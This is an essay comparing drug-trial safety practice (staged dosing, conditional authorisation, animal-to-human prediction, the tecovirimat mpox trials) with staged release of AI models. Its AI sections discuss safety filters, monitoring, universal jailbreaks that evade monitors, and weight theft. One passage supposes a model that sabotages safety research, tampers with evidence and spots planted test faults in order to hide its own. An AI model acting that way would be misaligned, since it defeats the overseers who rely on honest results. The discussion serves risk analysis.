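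European regulators issued guidance in 2007 and tightened it in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). Under the revised guidance, one person normally receives the drug first, perhaps with another on placebo at the same time. Staff observe them for a period that depends on how the drug works, and review all the data before anyone else in the group is dosed. Each higher dose begins the same way. Dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but less serious reactions. The trial may not then repeat that dose. The first dose should also be below the level expected to have an effect, unless the company has a robust scientific reason to go higher.

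Dosing one person first works very well against a drug like TGN1412, which within hours harmed everyone who received it. It works much less well against rarer harms. If a drug injures one person in ten, dosing a single volunteer will miss the harm 90% of the time, and dosing six will miss it 53% of the time. Slow harms can also appear after the trial has moved on to a higher dose, so the guideline requires each review to include late results from all earlier groups.

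### Authorisation under yearly review

European law applies similar reasoning to medicines already on sale. A company that cannot supply comprehensive data, for instance because the disease is too rare to study, can receive an authorisation under exceptional circumstances. *Navigating facilitated regulatory pathways during a disease X pandemic* (Simpson, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a conditional authorisation, under which the company continues its trials and submits the missing results later. With an exceptional-circumstances authorisation, it may never be possible to collect those results, and regulators may require no clinical data at all if the likely benefits are large enough. In return, the company accepts specific obligations and yearly reassessment.

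The smallpox drug tecovirimat received such an authorisation in January 2022, for smallpox and three related conditions including mpox. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2026) explains that regulators predicted its benefits from four studies in monkeys, two in rabbits, and data on how the drug behaves in the human body. The company had to report any new evidence each year and run a controlled trial if smallpox broke out.

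At the third yearly reassessment, results from human trials in mpox raised doubts about whether the drug worked. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a formal review that could maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and the drug lost its mpox indication. The power to withdraw therefore worked, but slowly. The agency's committee adopted its report in March 2026, 19 months after the first disappointing trial result came out in August 2024. The delay probably did little direct harm because patients tolerated the drug well, but 19 months would be a very large *d* for a dangerous product.

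The yearly reviews could draw only on events that had happened. Mpox spread widely enough for researchers to run trials, but there was no smallpox outbreak, so the obligation to run a smallpox trial has produced nothing. An authorisation that depends on later evidence gives little protection if the target condition does not occur until the protection is needed.

### "Cannot rule out" as a reason to act

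AI companies have adopted a voluntary version of this approach. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to stop it from helping with weapons, even though the company had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required those safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold or the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic reserved the right to relax the safeguards if later tests were reassuring.

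This decision still relied partly on an inability argument, because Anthropic had also ruled out the need for the next higher level of protection. Staged release can replace the claim that a model is harmless with the claim that it is not too dangerous for the available safeguards, but someone still has to support that claim with tests.

The safeguards included filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of material on weapons. Anthropic expected people to find new ways around the filters, so it planned to detect these methods and repair the filters quickly. Its staff generate many artificial variants of a newly discovered method and train a new filter on them. Anthropic had outlined the rest of the system in 2024. A model that needs little compute would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, and people would review the difficult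 cases. Anthropic could loosen some restrictions for customers with a legitimate need, such as safety testers, after checking their trustworthiness and purpose.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible response when a threshold is hard to apply, because the company has to explain its safety reasoning whether or not the model has crossed it.

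Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a developer whose models might sabotage the work of people relying on them can at first base its safety argument mainly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should also restrict the models' access, monitor their behaviour, and provide evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. For weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as those of 2025, with filter exemptions for trusted users, but says it cannot guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

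OpenAI delayed Astra while it could not rule out that the model had a critical hacking capability, then released it after concluding that it did. This sequence makes sense only if the company had become confident in its safeguards in the meantime, so the justification for release now depends mostly on the evidence about those safeguards.

### Who can order a withdrawal

A European regulator can revoke a medicine's authorisation against the company's wishes. The AI frameworks are mostly promises companies make about their own conduct, which they can rewrite. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces risk reports every three to six months and public safety goals. The goals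 are "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic replies that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may well be true, but it undermines the case for releasing a model on the grounds that it can be withdrawn, because a company that expects competitors to gain from its restraint has a standing reason not to withdraw it. Anthropic seems to accept this point, since the same policy says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

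Incident reporting also differs between drug trials and AI. The company behind a drug trial must report any suspected unexpected serious reaction to the regulator, the ethics committee and a European database, and must warn the trial's investigators and participants before the next planned dose. The Royal Statistical Society also wanted regulators to help companies pool such data, so that people planning a new trial could learn from all the earlier ones. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a process for sharing intelligence about threats with "relevant partners". That could help, since a trick that defeats one company's filters may defeat another's, but each company still decides what to share and with whom.

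### When stopping comes too late

The formula *n* × *p* × *d* assumes that harms are small enough to count. If the first harm is an epidemic, withdrawing the system the next day doesn't help much.

An uneventful first stage would also be very weak evidence that full release is safe. Suppose 1,000 people would like to use a model for an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with its help. Full release then carries about a 10% chance of catastrophe, but a first stage that reaches 100 of those people carries only a 1% chance, so it would pass without incident 99% of the time. If the first users are people the company has vetted, the stage may reach no attackers.

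Defenders of staged release answer that developers can learn from failed attempts without waiting for an attack. Making a weapon takes many steps, and Anthropic's safeguards target extended help with the whole process rather than single facts such as the formula of a nerve agent. If an attacker needed 50 conversations, and each had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker would go unnoticed only about 0.5% of the time.

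This is a good reply for clumsy attackers, but it relies heavily on each conversation having an independent chance of being detected. A method that hides one conversation from the monitors will probably hide the next 49. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that consistently get round the safeguards. Staged release can be justified against catastrophic misuse only if the company usually finds such methods before a capable attacker has finished using one, and nobody has published a record long enough to show this.

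A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. A defender of the staged view can accept this and treat publication as the last stage, after a long period of running the model only on the company's servers. The developer would learn a good deal about ordinary misuse during that period, but less about what people could do after retraining the model, because users of the hosted version cannot freely retrain it.

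Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled, so a company that relies on withdrawal also has to keep its weights secure. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice. The company's 2025 protections were mainly designed to stop criminals and other sophisticated groups without state backing. They explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, so the company might not be able to withdraw a model that one of them stole.

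The developer would never learn of some harm. At Northwick Park, the connection to the drug was obvious because six men fell ill together in a hospital while two others stayed well. Tecovirimat's weakness against mpox was harder to see because most patients recover anyway, and only placebo-controlled trials revealed it. Someone who builds a weapon with a model's help has strong reason to hide it, and there is no control group. A model that sabotages safety research could be even harder to catch because it might also tamper with the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that goes unnoticed.

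The most practical reply is for a company to measure detection directly, by having its own testers attack the live system without warning the staff who monitor it, then recording how many attacks the staff catch and how long they take to catch each one. For misuse, this is lawful if the testers ask for harmless material that the filters treat as dangerous. For sabotage, they can plant harmless faults in the company's own code. Such exercises would let the company measure *d* rather than assume it, which nobody can do for the probability of an epidemic. They would still cover only the kinds of attack that the testers had thought of, and a model that recognised the planted faults as a test could leave them alone and hide its own elsewhere.

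## How well animal results predict human outcomes, and why they fail

Animal testing has the longest record of any proxy, because doctors have gone on to give thousands of animal-tested drugs to people. Yet in *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019) found that rates of agreement between animal and human results ranged from 0 to 100% across 121 publications. They judged the evidence too prone to bias to show how reliable animal tests are overall. Some of the spread reflects real differences between drugs and diseases, but researchers also use "concordance", their word for this agreement, for several different quantities.

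### What the figures count

Suppose a company tests many drugs for liver damage, first in animals and then in people. Sensitivity is the share of the drugs harmful to people that also harmed the animals. Specificity is the share of the drugs harmless to people that were also harmless to the animals. Both start from the human result, which the company doesn't have when it decides whether to begin a human trial. For that decision it needs the predictive values, which start from the animal result. The positive predictive value is the share of drugs harmful to animals that are also harmful to people, and the negative predictive value is the share of drugs harmless to animals that are also harmless to people.

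A widely quoted figure of 71% is a sensitivity, the share of drugs' harmful effects in humans that also appeared in animal studies. It comes from *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000), which collected 221 such effects of 150 drugs from 12 companies. Each effect had been serious enough to end a drug's development, limit its dose, require monitoring or restrict who could take it. Company scientists counted a match when the animal studies showed damage to the same organ. Studies in rodents alone showed 43% of the effects, and studies in other species, mostly dogs, showed 63%. Agreement was best for the blood, the gut and the heart, and worst for the skin.

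The survey started with drugs that had harmed people, so it can't show how often animal tests falsely predict harm. It also covers only harms that appeared during development. Olson and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of drugs that companies had to withdraw from sale. Animal tests could have predicted only 4 of 24 harms in one review and 6 of 114 in the other. Many such harms are too rare to show up in a few dozen animals.

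In the survey, tests in rodents and non-rodents together caught about 70% of harms. They would have caught about 79% if they had missed harms independently, but they often missed the same ones. Separately written computer programs pose the same problem when they fail on the same inputs.

The IQ Consortium, a drug industry group, also covered false alarms in its analysis of 182 drugs. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) reports that the analysis found a positive predictive value of 43% and a negative predictive value of 86%. Liu and Fan take the negative predictive value to mean that a clean animal result strongly predicts a clean result in people. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the same analysis's sensitivity as 48% and its specificity as 84%.

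### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drugs are toxic in people. With the IQ sensitivity and specificity, the animal tests would sort them like this:

| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Clean in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 776 drugs with a clean animal result, 104 (13.4%) are toxic in people. The risk before any test was 20%, so a clean result removes only about a third of that risk. The negative predictive value is 86%, but calling every drug safe without testing any would be right 80% of the time. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* criticises the IQ analysis for basing its defence of animal testing almost entirely on the negative predictive value.

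Likelihood ratios measure the strength of a test separately from how common the harm is. A clean result is 0.52/0.84, or 0.62, times as likely for a toxic drug as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.62. A toxic result multiplies them by 0.48/0.16, or 3. The animal tests are therefore more informative when they find toxicity than when they don't. For a clean result to lower the risk from 20% to 1%, the tests would need a sensitivity of about 97% at the same specificity.

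An inability argument for an AI model also relies on a test that found no dangerous capability, so it is only as convincing as the proxy task is sensitive to that capability.

Testers can sometimes raise sensitivity by accepting more false alarms. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat, which can lead to dangerous rhythms. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* lists the results of a dog test on 114 drugs. At three times the human exposure, the test caught only 17% of the drugs that lengthen the interval in people and correctly cleared 92% of the rest. At ten times the exposure it caught 88% and cleared 76%, and at 30 times it caught all of them and cleared 58%. Overall accuracy was highest, at 86%, at three times the exposure, even though the test missed most of the drugs that lengthen the interval, because most of the 114 drugs don't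 lengthen it and the test rarely raised an alarm.

### Why approval rates are a poor measure of prediction

Critics of animal testing often cite a 5% rate of regulatory approval, which is much lower than any of these figures. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reported that rate for 281 therapies followed for at least ten years after the first animal study. Half of the therapies reached some human study, and 40% reached a randomised trial.

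Half the therapies never had a human test that could have contradicted the animal results, so the 5% is not the share of animal results that proved right. Sueur (2026), who wants to replace animal testing, warns in *The 5% Problem* against reading the figure as a direct measure of the failure of animal testing, since therapies are also dropped because of lack of money, manufacturing problems or badly designed trials. He adds, fairly, that a drug that worked in animals but did not help patients is still a failure of prediction.

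Approval rates also depend heavily on how many of the candidate drugs work in people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates would work, and that an animal test passes eight of them along with a tenth of the others. Only 7.5% of the 107 drugs it passes would work, but that is more than seven times the 1% rate among all the candidates.

Companies and doctors sometimes try treatments in people without convincing animal evidence. *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* (Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga, 2020) describes several treatments that failed in patients, including nimodipine for stroke and a booster vaccine against tuberculosis. When researchers later reviewed the animal studies, they found no convincing benefit. The animal results agreed with the human ones, but nobody had combined them in time to inform the human trials. For 31% of the therapies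 in Ineichen and colleagues' data that reached people, the first animal study came out after the first human one, so it couldn't have predicted the human result.

The same paper contains a more favourable figure, an "86% concordance" between animal and clinical studies. This is also easy to misread. It compares the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were positive, for 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each. If half of a drug's animal studies and half of its human studies were positive, the ratio would be a perfect 1, yet no single animal result need have told anyone what the next trial would find. The ratio and the approval rate don't even move together. Cancer had the highest approval rate of the fields compared, 20%, but a ratio of only 0.66. Diseases of the circulation, including stroke, had a ratio of 0.88 and an approval rate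 of 1%. (The cancer figures come from very few therapies.)

Probably the most useful comparison from the same data is the share of studies that were positive, which was 79% for animal studies, 62% for all clinical studies and 50% for randomised trials. These figures count studies rather than drugs, and Ineichen and colleagues relied on the original researchers' verdicts on whether a trial had succeeded. But the direction of the difference is hard to dismiss. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of rodent treatments for acute injuries, also found animal evidence consistently more favourable than the human results.

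### Why promising results do not carry over

Some promising animal results were wrong even about the animals. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, and by 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened the life of the standard ALS mouse. Only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, and only slightly. In a 2008 paper on the design of these studies, Scott and colleagues analysed records of 5,429 such mice. Survival varied with sex, litter, and how many copies of the disease gene a mouse had kept, and some mice had died of other causes. In a small experiment, differences like these can easily look like the effect of a drug. If journals then publish mainly the positive results, a useless drug can appear to have strong evidence behind it.

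Scott and colleagues retested eight compounds with larger, better balanced groups, and none of them prolonged survival. They concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise. This was a failure of internal validity, since the original results did not hold even in mice. For most of the eight drugs, careful mouse experiments would have predicted the failures later seen in much more expensive patient trials. Riluzole is the exception, because it showed no benefit in the careful mouse study but does help people slightly.

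Sueur argues that better experiments would not rescue animal testing, because drugs' apparent benefits shrink when researchers make animal experiments more rigorous. This doesn't follow, because if most of the drugs do little for patients, an experiment that finds little benefit in mice matches the human result better than one that finds a large benefit. The shrinking effects do show that there were fewer promising drugs than it seemed.

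A well-run experiment can still mislead if the animal has the symptoms without the disease. Another kind of ALS mouse carries an altered gene for the protein TDP43. Researchers had reported that these mice died within 200 days, but Perrin found that later generations lived for up to 400 days with no sign of disease, according to Scientific American. Many of the mice that did die early had blocked bowels, so a drug could keep such a mouse alive by helping its gut, whereas people with ALS usually die because their breathing muscles fail.

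In stroke research, the animals and the treatment often don't match the patients. A typical patient is old and has other illnesses, while researchers have frequently used young, healthy animals. Most animals don't naturally develop the diseased arteries behind many strokes, so researchers induce strokes by clamping a vessel or inserting a clot (Akhtar, 2015, *The Flaws and Human Harms of Animal Experimentation*). The drug NXY-059 passed animal tests that people in the field regarded as a model of the improved standards they had adopted in 1999, but its second large trial in patients failed in October 2006 (Gawrylewski, *The Trouble with Animal Models*). Ineichen and colleagues cite a comparison of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit was smaller in early trials than in animals, and smaller still in the final trials.

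Timing can matter just as much when tissue is dying. In cardiac arrest studies, also covered by Ineichen and colleagues, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, and people after about 19.4 minutes. Researchers could correct mismatches like these by using older, sicker animals and treating them later, but the studies would cost more and fewer drugs would appear effective.

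Differences between species are harder to fix. In 1993, 15 people with hepatitis B took fialuridine in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health. After about two to three months, some of their livers began to fail. Seven had severe liver damage, of whom five died and two survived with transplants. Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had shown no comparable damage. Later work suggested that the drug harmed people because human mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a transporter that lets it in, and mouse mitochondria do not. Randomisation and blinding would not have made this harm detectable in ordinary mice. TGN1412, the antibody that injured six volunteers at Northwick Park, is another case in which differences between species hid a danger.

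It is less clear how common such cases are. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the agreement between animals and people on liver damage at only about 50–60%, and attributes the shortfall to species differences. In another comparison, listed in *Animal to human translation*, cancer tests in rats and mice agreed with the human evidence for 146 of 287 drugs. Neither figure by itself shows how much of the disagreement is due to biology and how much to poor experiments.

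In *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal research?*, Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga argue that most animal models are bound to fail. In a later paper they support this with six treatments that had clear effects in people. Animal and human results agreed at least partly for three of them. Of the other three, steroids helped animals with head injuries but raised the death rate in patients, tirilazad helped animals with strokes but harmed people, and drugs that reduce surgical bleeding in people had given inconclusive results in animals. The animal studies were poor in all six cases, so Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga infer that something other than study quality must explain why only some results agreed.

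That is possible, but poor studies can also be right by luck. Akhtar goes further, claiming that animal experiments predicted benefit no better than a coin toss. Three agreements out of six can't support that, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

### The dispute over inflamed mice

Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same measurements. In 2013 Seok and colleagues compared how genes responded to burns, injury and bacterial toxin in people and in mice. Among genes whose activity had changed significantly in people, the responses of the matching mouse genes explained only 0 to 10% of the variation in the human responses, which is close to random. Akhtar quotes their advice to concentrate on human disease instead of relying on mouse models, and their observation that nearly 150 trials of drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients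 had all failed.

Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed Seok and colleagues' data in 2015 and reported the opposite result, that gene responses in the mice closely resembled those in people. They compared only genes whose activity changed significantly in both species, and most of these changed in the same direction.

The disagreement is mostly about which genes to count. Seok and colleagues asked how much of the human response appears in mice, which is similar to asking about sensitivity. Takao and Miyakawa showed that genes that change in both species tend to change in the same direction. This is a real finding, because unrelated changes would match in direction only about half the time. But a researcher who has only mouse data can't select the genes that also changed in people. To predict the human response, that researcher needs to know what share of all the genes that changed in mice also changed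 the same way in patients. This share corresponds to a positive predictive value, and neither group made it the main comparison.

Even good evidence about genes would not fully settle whether mice predict how people respond to a treatment, because a mouse could share most of the human response and still lack the part that a drug acts on.

### Why more tests do not make up for a worse model

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though laboratories became far faster at making and testing candidates. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) offers a mathematical explanation. It treats a disease model, such as a sick mouse or a dish of cells, as a way of scoring drugs, and defines the model's predictive validity as the correlation, *ρ*, between those scores and how the drugs perform in people.

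Suppose both sets of results follow a bell curve. A drug that scores *y* standard deviations above average in the model will then, on average, score *ρ* × *y* standard deviations above average in people. A company that screens 1,000 drugs can set its threshold at the top one in 1,000, which is 3.09 standard deviations above average. If *ρ* is 0.5, a drug at that threshold will, on average, score 1.55 standard deviations above average in people.

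Now the company switches to a cheaper model that can screen 10,000 drugs, with a *ρ* of 0.4. The bar for the top one in 10,000 is 3.72, so the expected result is 0.4 × 3.72, or 1.49. Ten times as many tests do not make up for a loss of 0.1 in the correlation. If *ρ* falls to 0.3, even 100,000 drugs are not enough, because the bar rises only to 4.26 and the expected result falls to 1.28. Very high scores are so rare on a bell curve that each tenfold increase in testing raises the bar by less than the one before, while any drop in *ρ* reduces the expected result proportionally.

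Several mediocre tests in a row are also a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of the drugs would succeed in people and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with human outcomes finds one successful drug for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. Adding a test can even make the final selection worse if it largely repeats an earlier one and correlates weakly with human outcomes.

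These results come from a mathematical model of drug discovery, and the exact numbers depend on the bell curves it uses. In practice, companies rarely know the correlation *ρ*. To tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 reliably, researchers would need human results for about 1,000 drugs tested in each of the two models being compared. A drug company can therefore see immediately that a new method is ten times faster, but may never find out that it predicts human results slightly less well.

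Scannell and Bosley also suggest why average validity might have fallen. A model that predicts well leads to good treatments, and researchers then have less reason to keep working on that disease. The models still in heavy use would then tend to be the ones that haven't worked. If this hypothesis is right, a rising failure rate could reflect harder remaining problems as well as a fault common to all animal tests.

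### The Groenen exchange and the drugs nobody tried

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, July 2026) combined 32 publications on drugs that entered human trials between 1963 and 2017. NAMs are "new approach methodologies", here meaning methods such as human tissue on chips and computer models. The average failure rate was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to about 80% in the 1980s, and rose to about 91% in the 2010s. On average, companies attributed 77% of failures to biological reasons such as poor efficacy or toxicity, and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons.

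Groenen objected in a letter to the journal that the study confused where a drug fails with why it fails. A drug may do in people exactly what it did in animals and still fail because its developers chose the wrong biological target, patients or dose. He blamed the whole chain of decisions in drug development, and suggested that rising standards and companies' readiness to abandon drugs early keep failure rates high. He noted that AstraZeneca had raised its success rate from 4% to 19% by improving several of these decisions.

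Filipova and colleagues replied in September that they had neither measured how well animals predict human results nor called animal models the root cause of failure. They also pointed out that AstraZeneca had changed many things at once, including its use of human tissue models, so its improvement can't show which change mattered. This is a fair reply to Groenen, but it concedes a lot, because the July paper's highlights had presented the 77% as "highlighting limits of animal testing", and a count of companies' stated reasons can't establish that. Several of the paper's authors work for groups that oppose animal experiments or for companies that develop alternatives. They disclosed this and registered their methods in advance, and nobody seems to dispute the counts.

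The study's most important gap is that it left out drugs that companies dropped after animal tests. Groenen noted this omission. Filipova and colleagues acknowledged it, but replied that nobody knows whether those drugs would have failed in people, so leaving them out can't count in favour of animal testing.

The earlier table shows how much this could matter. Suppose companies had also dropped 200 other drugs because they were toxic in animals. If all 200 would have harmed people, the animal tests caught 296 of 400 toxic drugs, and their sensitivity was 74% instead of 48%. If none would have harmed people, the sensitivity stays at 48%, but the specificity falls from 84% to 67%. The record of drugs that reached people is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether animal testing prevented 200 harmful trials or kept up to 200 usable drugs from patients.

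A drug with a clean animal result has a 13.4% chance of harming people, regardless of how many of the drugs dropped for toxicity would have been harmful, because it is not one of them. How much the animal tests reduced the risk is still unknown. The risk before testing would have been 33% if all the dropped drugs were harmful and 17% if none were, so the tests could have cut it by more than half or hardly changed it.

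### What evidence could settle it

For drugs that do reach people, companies could write down before the first human trial what the animal results lead them to expect for each organ, then publish the outcome either way. This would give both the positive and negative predictive values without anyone choosing afterwards which findings count as a match. Collecting more records alone would help less. Liu and Fan assembled data on 7,565 drugs, but they kept only drugs with at least one recorded harm in animals and one in people, and they had to estimate how often a harm was truly absent from both.

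Researchers cannot ethically give people a drug they expect to be poisonous in order to check an animal result. They could instead take drugs with known effects in people and test them in animals, with staff who don't know which drugs are which. About 100 drugs known to cause a particular harm and 100 known not to would be enough to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of the animal tests to within roughly ten percentage points. The sample should include drugs that came into use before modern animal testing, because animal results played no part in selecting them. The study would use a lot of animals, which many of the people most interested in the answer would oppose.

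To find out why animal results fail to predict human outcomes, several laboratories could test the same drugs in the same species, once in the usual way and once with randomised, blinded groups of older and sicker animals treated as late in the disease as patients are. If the better experiments agreed much more closely with known human results, Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga would be wrong to think that most models are bound to fail. If agreement barely improved, species differences would be the more likely explanation, and money spent on better animal experiments would do more good in research on human tissue.

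## What made some bridges from animals to people reliable

A regulator cannot tell from average success rates whether to believe a particular animal result. It is more useful to study cases where people relied on an animal prediction and researchers later checked it in patients, because these can show which step of the argument was right and which was wrong. There are very few such cases, and the best documented come from outbreaks of mpox and Ebola, when researchers had patients to study.

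### Tecovirimat and the mpox trials

Tecovirimat blocks VP37, a protein that smallpox, mpox and related viruses need to leave an infected cell in the form that spreads through the body. The drug limits the spread of an infection but does not repair existing damage. The FDA approved it for smallpox in 2018, based on animal studies and on safety data from 359 healthy adults, according to *From neglected to notoriety*. The European authorisation of 2022 also covered mpox.

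The animal researchers already knew that timing might matter. In *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*, Russo, Grosenbach and colleagues (2018) had 62 macaques inhale a usually lethal dose of monkeypox virus, which causes mpox. Of the 54 assigned to tecovirimat, 49 survived, compared with two of the eight on placebo. Every animal that started treatment within five days survived. Four of the six due to start on day 6 survived, as did all six in the day-7 group and three of the six in the day-8 group. Two of the three deaths in the day-8 group came before the first dose. Animals that started on day 5 or later were sicker at the peak than those treated earlier, though they recovered sooner than those on placebo.

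The effective dose differed between species, so the developers compared concentrations in the blood to choose a human dose. Reaching 90% survival took at least 10 mg per kilogram of body weight in monkeys but 40 mg in rabbits, according to *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Treatment Options of Monkeypox*. The European Medicines Agency reports that a blood concentration of 169 nanograms per millilitre, measured at its lowest point between doses, protected animals, and that this figure informed the human dose of 600 mg twice a day.

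The mpox outbreaks then made placebo-controlled trials possible. PALM007, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, studied clade I, the more dangerous form of the virus. The other three trials studied clade II. The figures below come from the agency's review, except those for STOMP, which come from *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). A ratio above 1 favours the drug.

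| Trial | Patients | Median days from symptoms to treatment | Tecovirimat vs placebo | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | 597 | 6 | Lesions resolved in 7 vs 8 days | 1.13 (0.97–1.31) |
| STOMP | 336 | 8 | 83% vs 84% resolved by day 29 | 0.98 (0.74–1.31) |
| UNITY | 480 | 9 | Lesions fully healed in 17.5 vs 17.6 days | 1.02 (0.92–1.12) |
| PLATINUM-UK | 35 | 7 | Lesions resolved in 6 vs 6 days | 0.93 (0.42–2.02) |

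PLATINUM-UK had planned to recruit 500 people, and its results provide almost no evidence on their own. The results of the other three trials are hard to attribute to chance, partly because their patients were so different. In PALM007 the median age was 11 and the average patient had 487 lesions. In STOMP the patients were adults with a median of nine lesions, according to NIAID's *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox* (2025). The drug did no better on secondary outcomes. Among STOMP patients with severe pain, average pain scores fell by 3.2 points on the drug and 3.1 on placebo. After 14 days in PALM007, about half the patients in each group tested negative for the virus, according to CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*.

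Too low a dose doesn't seem to be the explanation. Drug levels in PALM007 patients were similar to those in healthy volunteers, so the part of the bridge that concerned dosing held up. (STOMP had no data on whether patients actually took their capsules.)

### Whether the bridge failed or people used it in the wrong conditions

SIGA, the drug's manufacturer, argues that the patients started treatment too late. In mpox, the amount of virus in the blood has usually peaked by the time lesions appear, and a drug that works by limiting the virus's spread can do little after that. All four trials required patients to have lesions or other visible signs of disease.

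There was evidence for this explanation before the trial results came out. In one of the monkey studies behind the original authorisation, starting treatment on day 4 or 5 greatly reduced the number of lesions, while monkeys first treated on day 6 had about as many as those given placebo. Without such earlier evidence, the explanation could easily be an excuse, since animals and patients always differ in some way that can be blamed after a failure.

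In December 2023, eight months before the first trial result, a mathematical model also suggested that timing mattered. *Early administration of tecovirimat shortens the time to mpox clearance* (Nguyen, Marc and colleagues, 2023) combined the drug's effect on virus in monkeys, its concentrations in healthy volunteers, and virus measurements from 54 untreated patients. Some of the researchers worked for SIGA. They estimated that early in an infection each infected cell leads to 5.6 more, so the drug must block more than 1 − 1/5.6, or 82%, of virus production for the infection to shrink. Blocking 90% takes three to five days of dosing. The model predicted that starting treatment when symptoms appeared would clear the virus about six days sooner, and that treatment would have to start before the virus peaked in the skin, about two days after symptoms began. By that estimate, the typical patient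 in the four trials started treatment four to seven days after the peak.

However, the estimate of the peak is shaky. The earliest sample from any of the 54 patients came three days after symptoms began, so the model estimated the typical peak from the later decline. The model also predicted how long the virus would last, which may differ from how long a patient is ill.

In October 2026, a macaque study funded by SIGA and designed partly by its employees tested the timing of treatment directly. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, injected 32 animals with clade II virus and divided them into four groups of eight. Three groups started treatment on days 2, 5 and 9 respectively, and the fourth went untreated. Lesions first appeared around day 5, and virus in the blood of untreated animals peaked on day 9.

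With treatment from day 2, only two of the eight animals developed lesions that progressed beyond flat spots. Starting on day 5 reduced the total burden of such lesions about 35-fold. Starting on day 9 had no effect on virus in the blood and hardly any on the total number of lesions. Rössler and colleagues describe treatment from day 9 as largely ineffective, although they estimated that it reduced progressing lesions sixfold, with an interval that only just includes no effect. Groups of eight are too small to rule out some benefit from late treatment. The staff counting lesions also knew which animals had received the drug.

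The study also found that the drug prevented lesions but did not make them heal faster in any group, even when treatment started early. All four mpox trials used healing time as their main outcome, so if people respond as macaques do, the trials could have missed a real benefit even in patients treated early. This explanation is weaker than the one about timing because it came after the trials had failed. It also doesn't explain why pain and virus levels did not improve.

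These macaque results fit the trials well, but they cannot show why the drug failed in people. Using another macaque study to explain the failure assumes that macaques predict how patients respond to tecovirimat, which is the question at issue.

There is little direct evidence on early treatment in people. In PALM007 the ratio was 1.30 for patients who started treatment within four days of symptoms, 1.12 for those who started after five to seven days, and 1.03 for those who started later. SIGA's explanation predicts this pattern, but the gap between the earliest and latest groups is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. A quarter of STOMP patients started within five days, and their results slightly favoured placebo. In UNITY only about a fifth started that early.

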